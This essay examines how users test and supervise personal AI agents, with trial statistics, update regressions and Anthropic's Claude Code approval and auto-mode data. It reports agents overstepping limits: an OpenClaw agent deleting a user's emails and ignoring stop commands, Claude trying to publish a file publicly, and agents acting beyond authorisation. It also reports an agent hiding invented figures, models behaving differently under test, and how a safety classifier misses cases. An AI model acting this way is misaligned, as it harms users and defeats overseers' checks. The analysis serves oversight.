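A user may also be wrong about whether an agent resembles her. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. The car drove in an aggressive style, a defensive style, another student's style and the student's own, but the researchers did not tell students that one style was their own. Overall, students preferred a more defensive style than their own. On each driving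 task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. The style students thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style.

The study was small, the simulator gave no sensation of movement, and the preference for defensive driving was statistically clear on only two of the four tasks. Still, it suggests that a user who complains that her agent doesn't sort email the way she does may be comparing it with how she thinks she sorts email, or with how she would like to.

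### Shared values and shared reasons

Sharing a user's values is different from sharing her method, but research on shared values has a similar weakness, in that similarity is partly a matter of perception. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) describes an experiment in which 89 people completed a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and self-direction. They then met five agents that advised them on entering a building to rescue a hostage. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each stressed a different pair of values, ranging from the participant's most important to the least.

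Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values they judged to be similar to theirs, with a correlation of 0.46. However, the agent built around their top two values, which was meant to seem the most similar, got a lower similarity rating than the one built around their third and fourth values. The evidence is therefore only a correlation between two sets of ratings, and participants who liked an agent might have rated it higher on both. Mehrotra suspects that some of the participants' most important values seemed irrelevant to a hostage rescue. If so, an agent may seem to share a user's values in one task but not in another.

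In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used language models to separate agreement about a decision from agreement about the reasons for it. They measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on the competing value. The second gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the other option, and the third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

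When participants chose whom to ask for advice, 40% of their choices went to the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. This was about ten percentage points more than for the adviser that shared only their decision, and eight more than for the one that shared both. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. The adviser that shared both did better relative to the others, although no adviser was consistently preferred. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices when the task was to give advice and 38% when it was to act on their behalf.

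People may therefore welcome a challenge to their decision when they keep the final say, and want closer agreement when they don't. But the new tasks were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option a participant's values favoured instead of asking what the participant would do. The refusals also show that a user may not let an agent act for her even if it shares her reasons and decisions.

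How much people care whether an AI reasons like a person seems to depend on the stakes. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between three hypothetical AI systems of equal accuracy. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign, and one reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority preferred the last in only 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. Scheduling team meetings, the example closest to a personal agent's tasks, was among those where people were least likely to have any preference.

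*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) supports the same conclusion, if its model of trust is right. In that paper, a mismatch in values reduced a user's trust in a robot mainly when the danger was high. Matching values did not guarantee trust, which stayed low when human and robot were both extremely averse to risk and the robot's caution seemed excessive. Language-model agents with similar values rated each other as more trustworthy in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), but this adds little evidence about users because no people did any of the rating.

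### Different methods can catch different mistakes

An assistant that works as its user does may share her blind spots. If she has forgotten that her pharmacy changed its email address, and the agent copies her usual search, both will miss the receipts sent from the new address. A program that scans every attachment would find them. Users can also find agreement comfortable. In the user study *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an AI agent that adapted to people's opinions in a neutral tone gained their trust and was also the most effective at reinforcing what they already believed.

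A well-known example of a sound but surprising method is Move 37, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts at first, but as Terry and colleagues recount, detailed analysis showed it to be excellent. Anyone who trusted the program less because of the surprise was mistaken. But the experts had time to analyse the move, and users rarely have time to analyse how an agent carries out an errand. People also remember Move 37 because it turned out well, and they are less likely to remember surprising moves that were simply bad.

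People can also do worse by refusing unfamiliar help. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), participants showed little interest in AI assistance, even after learning that language models had done well on the same tasks and outscored them.

How much a user gains from an agent's different method depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each would be wrong on 10% of tasks. If their errors are unrelated, she would be right on 90% of the tasks the agent gets wrong, so she could in principle correct its errors on 9% of all tasks. If she would also make half of the agent's errors, that falls to 5%, and if she would make all of them, she can correct none. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) derives the general rule that, for a given accuracy on each side, a second judge can add less when more of the errors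 coincide.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. Going with whichever of them is more confident probably can't improve on their individual accuracy if they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, but it can if they have different expertise and the correlation is 0.40.

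A person and a program that use different methods may still make the same mistake, such as misreading a faded receipt. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the forecasting errors of people and language models tended to coincide. The researchers tried prompting the models to correct for human errors, to argue against the obvious view, or to rely on different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative.

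In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI's confidence was of little use in deciding when to consult a person, because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On low-confidence items, showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they seldom overrode the AI's mistakes.

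Seeing the agent's answer first may be part of the problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that AI assistance can make people more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy may then stay the same while they become less useful as a check on the AI. A user can avoid some of this by doing a little of the work before she looks at the agent's answer. She might add up one month's receipts by hand before opening the agent's spreadsheet to compare totals.

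## What a probationary period can establish

A user who has just installed an agent doesn't know how often it makes mistakes. She can get a rough estimate from a *probationary period*, a trial with narrow permissions and close review, and then decide what to allow it to do.

She first sorts the agent's possible actions into *action classes*, groups of actions with similar consequences, such as reading, drafting, sending, paying and deleting. At first the agent may only read and draft, because a bad draft wastes a minute of her time and a wrong payment could do far more harm. She writes down what will count as a failure, then logs each task with the request, the result, any failure, and anything unexpected about how the agent got there. Where she can, she takes the entries from her sent folder, her bin and her bank statement rather than from the agent's own account of its work, since the agent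 that invented bill amounts in the office study mentioned nothing unusual.

At the end of the trial, the user follows a rule she chose beforehand. For example, the agent may send routine replies after 60 acceptable drafts, but loses that permission if it ever writes to the wrong person.

Manu Kumar Jain, who runs the AI company G42 India, compares an AI agent to a capable intern who has not yet earned trust. He expects people to hand over authority gradually as the agent proves reliable. NDTV Profit reports that he had used four or five leading agents without giving any of them his main email account, his credit card or access to UPI, India's instant payment system. He also wants agents to ask before important actions, offer ways to undo mistakes, and keep complete records. These are an executive's opinions, not research findings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor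 and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for organisations, which could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a sealed-off pilot into real use.

A probationary period can establish less about an agent than about an intern. A manager who sees an intern handle email carefully can reasonably expect some care with petty cash, but an agent that is good at email may still be bad at payments. An update can also change the agent soon after it passes probation, so its earlier performance may no longer be a good guide.

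### How many tasks are enough

An agent that fails at random on 10% of tasks has a 90% chance of getting through one task without a failure, an 81% chance of getting through two, and about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of getting through 29. A user who has seen 29 tasks without a failure can therefore conclude that the failure rate is below 10%, unless she has seen a run that an agent with a higher failure rate, or one of exactly 10%, would produce less than one time in twenty.

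The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tasks is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean tasks. The bound is a pessimistic limit, not an estimate, so an agent with 29 clean tasks may in fact fail very rarely.

The calculation assumes that the user notices every failure. If she notices only half, an agent that fails 20% of the time appears to fail 10% of the time, and the bound doubles.

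| Tasks with no failure noticed | Upper bound if she notices every failure | Upper bound if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | none |
| 29 | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Users may notice fewer than half of an agent's errors on some tasks. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants could not tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong until someone gave them the answers.

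A trial with a failure is still useful. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the user needs 46 tasks instead of 29 to get below 10%. She shouldn't decide that the failure was a fluke and restart the count. If she restarts after every failure, an agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually complete 29 tasks in a row without a failure, after about 200 tasks on average. This is the main reason to fix the rule in advance.

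Long trials also take a lot of time. Reviewing 299 tasks at two minutes each takes ten hours. For things people do rarely, no realistic trial gives a useful bound on the failure rate. A family that takes three trips a year would have only three bookings to judge by after a year, and three clean bookings are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

### Counting drafts and deletions separately

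Suppose that over six weeks an agent drafts 120 replies and suggests deleting 20 emails. The user finds one bad draft, which gave the plumber the wrong date, and no bad deletion suggestions.

| Action class | Tasks | Failures noticed | Upper bound if she notices every failure | Upper bound if she notices half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 120 | 1 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Deleting | 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
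| Both together | 140 | 1 | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The agent has a cleaner record on deleting, but she knows much less about how reliably it does this. If she relied on the bottom row and let the agent clear 3,000 old emails, a failure rate of 13.9%, which is consistent with her log, would mean about 417 wrong deletions.

The 20 deletions may also be weaker evidence than they look. If 15 of them were the same shop's newsletter, the agent made only six separate decisions, one about the newsletter and five about other things. Six decisions without an error give a bound of 39%.

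At 20 deletions every six weeks, the user would need about 21 months to reach 299. A better plan is to make mistakes easy to undo, for instance by having the agent move emails to a folder that she reviews and empties once a month. She should also track sending separately from drafting. A good drafting record shows that the text is usually right, but not whether the agent picks the right recipient or holds back messages that shouldn't be sent.

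### When the real work differs from the trial

However many tasks an agent completes in a trial, the count doesn't cover kinds of task that the trial left out. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February 2026, had in effect run a probationary period. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had used the same workflow on a small "toy inbox" for weeks before pointing the agent at her real one.

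Yue thinks her real inbox was big enough to trigger *compaction*. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the agent software replaces earlier material with a shorter version, and she believes her instruction to confirm before acting was lost then. The agent then announced a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not already on its list of emails to keep, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks," Yue wrote.

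This account may be incomplete. Yue had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she didn't know whether she had missed one. The agent also gave a different account. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, when she asked whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and that it had violated it. But her question restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the agent's context window while it was deleting the emails.

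If Yue is right about compaction, the failure could not have occurred on the toy inbox, which was too small to fill the context window. She would have learned no more about it from 299 clean runs there than from 29. She needed a trial on an inbox the size of her real one, with the agent unable to delete anything.

Yue's rule was only an instruction, and the agent could delete her emails all along. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an instruction typed into the chat is likely to fade as the software compresses the conversation, whereas the agent's separate memory file is kept. The agent wrote her rule into that file after deleting her emails. An agent can still disobey a rule in its memory file, so a user is safer if her email service lets her give the agent permission to read emails but not delete them.

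A trial can also test whether the user can stop the agent. After Yue's agent ignored her commands, other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Interrupting a harmless task during the trial would have shown her which command worked from her phone.

Even the wording of requests can matter. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in several phrasings, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". The phrasing affected some models' success a good deal, although most still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail or changed the data format. A user who typed every trial request carefully at her desk therefore has weaker evidence about how the agent will handle requests she later dictates on a bus.

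### When the agent changes

A trial tests only the version of the agent in use at the time. An update that makes the agent better on average can still leave the user worse off if the new version fails in cases where she learned to trust the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

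They tested the idea by having paid online workers play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as getting every blue square wrong. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Anyone who always accepted Marvin's advice would break even on average, so players needed to learn the pattern to expect a profit.

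Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the new version made only errors that the old version would also have made. If it made errors of a new kind, players did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

The payoffs show why. A player who knows the old pattern perfectly and sees 100 objects would accept the 80 good recommendations and earn $3.20. If the new version is wrong on only 15 objects, but 10 of those are among the 80 she trusts, then until she notices, she would earn $2.80 on the other 70 and lose $1.60 on the 10, for a total of $1.20.

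Bansal and colleagues also retrained some simple prediction programs on more data. In the worst case, a program that predicts deaths in hospital, the new version was better overall but got right only 40% of the cases that the earlier one had got right. Language models also seem to lose some abilities between versions, but far fewer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of *regressions*, or losses of something the older version could do, was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a rubric that the model worked through in steps. The researchers suspect that a small shift in one step can change the verdict. If so, regressions may be more likely in an agent's errands, which have many steps, than in single answers.

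Users can't rely on the new version to identify where it has got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested six updates on six sets of questions and found that no single warning sign predicted which answers would go wrong. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, but not on harder maths or code. Both studies tested answers rather than actions, so they show that updates introduce errors but don't measure how often an update makes an agent fail at errands it used to complete.

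An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes that affected the coding agent Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a related agent for other kinds of computer work.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour, which made the agent seem forgetful and choose tools oddly. On 16 April it instructed the model to keep its messages short, which made its code worse and lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. At first it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce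 the problems. A user with a few dozen log entries would have had little chance of identifying them.

Users may not know that anything has changed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers sometimes update a model without changing its API address, so a product built on that model can start behaving differently even if its maker has changed nothing. People who run their own agent software can at least record its version. For example, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists changes to automations, backups and how the agent finds installed skills.

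A strict response would be to repeat the trial after every update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes this for institutions, which would suspend an agent as soon as its model version changed, discard the old record of its normal behaviour, and reinstate it only after it passed new tests. A private user who did the same might never finish a trial, because 299 tasks at three a day take about 100 days, and Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months in 2026.

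She could instead keep a few dozen old tasks whose right answers she knows and rerun them after an update. She would leave sending, paying and deleting switched off until the agent passes. This test would catch only large changes. An agent whose failure rate had doubled from 3% to 6% would still complete 29 tasks without a failure about one time in six.

### Behaviour under observation

Employees on probation have a reason to be on their best behaviour, and some relax afterwards. In *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods* (1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2001), Riphahn and Thalmaier studied absence from work in Germany, where full protection against dismissal starts after six months in a job. They used 799 survey records of people in their first year with an employer and compared how many had missed at least one day.

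The share of workers with an absence was 29% among those with five or six months' service and 43% among those with seven or eight. Some increase is expected, since people who have been in a job longer have had more time to fall ill, so the researchers checked whether the jump at six months was bigger than the steps around it. The difference was not statistically significant for the whole sample, but it was for white-collar staff, whose share rose from 27.5% to 51.9%. Among white-collar workers in the public sector, who almost always have exactly six months' probation, the share rose from 29% to 75%, but those figures come from only 17 and 20 records.

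Ichino and Riphahn (2001) give firmer evidence in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, which followed 858 white-collar recruits at an Italian bank week by week for a year. The recruits gained protection against dismissal after their twelfth week, and the number of days they missed per week then more than doubled.

An employer who judged these people by their first months would have underestimated how often they would later be absent. Some may have been working while ill during probation rather than shirking afterwards, but the forecast would be wrong either way.

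An agent has no contract to win, so the analogy with employees is loose, but language models do sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A trial can also overstate how well an agent will perform later for a simpler reason. While the agent only drafts, the user corrects its mistakes, and her corrections stay in the conversation and help with the next task. Once she stops reviewing, the agent loses that help and may make more mistakes, even if it would respond to the same messages in exactly the same way. She can check for both effects by continuing to review a few randomly chosen tasks, without telling the agent, after she widens its permissions. If failures are clearly more common than in the trial, the trial's bound on the failure rate no longer applies.

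### Agents with the same success rate

Two agents can have equally good records and deserve different permissions. Suppose a user has ten regular tasks. One agent always succeeds at eight and always fails at the other two, while another has an 80% chance of success at each. During the trial, the user can find the two tasks the first agent fails at and keep them for herself, but she would have to check every task she gives the second agent.

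Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as *outcome consistency*. They run each task several times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then average the results over all tasks. A task's result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The consistent agent in the example scores 1 and the other scores 0.36. The measure is useful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails at everything also scores 1.

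*Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it succeeded. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how sure it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure. But an agent that claims to be 80% sure every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its answers don't help the user choose which tasks to check. The researchers therefore also measured *discrimination*, which is how often the agent was more confident about a success than about a failure.

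The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks that required web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated customer-service requests to an airline. They ran each task five times. These are laboratory tasks, but the browsing and file work is fairly close to what people ask of a personal agent.

Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although the models became much more accurate. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, improved noticeably. Discrimination, or how well its confidence separates successes from failures, improved on the airline requests but hardly at all on the browsing and file tasks, where some of the newest models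 were worse than their predecessors. A user therefore can't rely on an agent's confidence to decide which results to check.

The study used only one kind of agent software for each set of tasks and minimized the models' randomness where that setting was available, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible harm the rest. A user can likewise tolerate a few clumsy drafts during a trial but withdraw a permission after one serious breach. The researchers also argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but unfit to work unattended.

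A user can test an agent's consistency at home while it is only reading and drafting, since repeating those tasks does no harm. If she asks it to sort the same fifty emails three times and gets three different results, she learns that it is inconsistent, which a single correct sorting would not have shown. She can't repeat payments this way, which is another reason to start with harmless kinds of action.

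### What the log shows about method

A count of successes doesn't reflect how the agent got each correct result. The agent that cancelled a dental appointment before booking the new one would score a success, but the user could also see from a log the risk it took. She can act on that one example, without waiting for 29, by adding a rule that the agent must book the new appointment before cancelling the old one.

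She also learns from the log what is normal for this agent, so she can notice when it departs from its habits. But if the trial had no bad runs to compare with the good ones, she can't tell whether a habit such as writing programs is associated with wrong results.

A change in the order of an agent's steps is a poor sign of a problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating the same task tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a varying order. If an agent checks the calendar before the email on Monday and after it on Tuesday, the change probably doesn't indicate a problem, unless the order affects the result, as it does with cancelling and booking.

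Knowing how an agent works can also help a user anticipate failures that the trial was too small to produce. Yue's agent succeeded for weeks on the toy inbox, and the results alone showed no sign of trouble. A user who asked where the agent kept her instruction to wait, and learned that it shared a limited space with the emails, could have guessed that a much bigger inbox might crowd it out.

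## How users supervise agents as they gain experience

Few people keep reviewing everything an agent does once they are used to it. The largest published records of how they supervise agents instead come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could approve each action, turn on full auto-approval, or interrupt the agent while it worked.

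Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

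### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests that users slowly build trust. The longest turns also lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which fits with users becoming bolder. But auto-approval is a form of reliance, which can rise even if trust doesn't. Some people probably never wanted the approval prompts and took a while to change the setting.

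Users may also have changed how they supervise. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approval, interrupting becomes her main way to stop the agent. Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the work.

However, experienced users could interrupt more often without watching more closely than beginners. Suppose users interrupt 25% of turns in auto-approved sessions and none in other sessions, and all sessions have about the same number of turns. Increasing the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 10%, close to the 9% that Anthropic observed. This example is simplified, since real users surely interrupt other sessions too. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

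Users often interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14%.

Auto-approval may be more common among experienced users because cautious users left. Suppose 20 out of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 stay and 50 of the others give up, the auto-approval rate rises to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The most experienced users were certainly unusual. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026 and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Its curves pool everyone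 who reached a given number of sessions, so Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th to tell whether users changed their behaviour or cautious users left.

All four explanations are probably partly right. None of them shows that users' trust is well *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how well the agent does each kind of task. To tell, Anthropic would need to know whether users mainly auto-approve the kinds of task the agent does well. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who relied on Claude Code more as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the staff work for the company that makes it.

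People may supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments.

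Knowledge of the task also affects how much people hand over. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert, meaning someone who knows the subject of the task well, whether or not she has used the agent for long.

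Novices also gave up more easily. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed and ended without any code written, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's. This makes it more plausible that struggling users leave the product, though abandoning a session doesn't mean they did.

### What a record of approvals is worth

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that sets in after people have approved many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command.

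A 97% approval rate could reflect careful review. If only 1% of permission prompts were for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervise agents. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

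Anthropic tested people's attention directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automated check that blocks risky actions.

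The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode's automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, which is well below their overall rate. The testers and auto mode therefore seem to have missed some of the same dangers.

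Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate did not change.

If a user paid as little attention as these testers, a record of 300 approvals mostly shows that she kept approving actions, though she may think she inspected 300 successes. In a trial, 299 clean tasks would give her an upper bound of 1% on the agent's failure rate, but that bound rises to about 7% if she notices only 13.6% of failures. She may discover some failures later, when a program stops working or a file goes missing, but she is less likely to discover that the agent copied a private document to the wrong place.

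A user's trust may grow even as her evidence gets weaker. After 50 uneventful approvals, she has more reason to expect the next request to be safe, so she reads it less carefully. If nothing visibly goes wrong, she counts that as another success.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone working on her own project. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The planted commands were also the kind that auto mode is designed to block.

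The results may not transfer to everyday errands, either. A developer has to work out what a long command will do, whereas most people can spot a mistake in a two-line message to their landlord. An errand agent that asks for approval only before sending or paying would also take much longer to make its fiftieth request.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model also graded the harm.

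### When an automated check replaces the user's review

After these tests, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large business customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. This extends auto mode beyond coding, but the data Anthropic published with the change covers only Claude Code.

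In the check Anthropic describes, actions that change nothing, such as reading files, go ahead at once, and so do edits inside the user's project. Everything else goes to a language model classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision.

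When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

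The classifier also does not treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission to act. A rule like this might have stopped the gym agent in Melbourne from acting on its user's question about the waiting list.

In tests on Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

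A user of auto mode relies on both the agent and the check. If a week passes without trouble, she may not know whether the agent attempted nothing risky or the check stopped it several times. She would learn little from that week about how the same model behaves in other software without the check.

She also sees less of how the agent works. The prompts showed her each command, even if she seldom read them closely, whereas the check reroutes the agent while she is doing something else. The check is also meant to catch harmful or unauthorised actions, not poor work. If the agent saved a spreadsheet of invented bill amounts in the project folder, the classifier would not review that action. The user still has to check the result herself, but she may have more time to do so if she no longer has to approve every command.

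### Students using an agent for everyday tasks

Most people who try a personal agent have no history with it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes a usability test of two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The 31 participants were generally impressed but often misunderstood what the agents could do. Users with that misunderstanding have trouble knowing what to check.

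In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent that can take many kinds of action. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
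|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The same students trusted the agent less with the email than with most other tasks, and they were much keener for it to ask first. All 20 commented that it had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without her approval.

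Unlike the language-class agent in the study by Oh and colleagues, this agent followed its instructions, which were to write the email and send it. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. This suggests that people can also object when an agent follows instructions but skips a step they expected.

The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the distrust may reflect its content. Pochampally and colleagues argue that students' comfort depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than on how high the stakes are, because students were comfortable with the assignment check. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could inspect before doing anything, so the two tasks also differ in whether the agent acted or advised. The researchers acknowledge that their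 design can't separate these factors.

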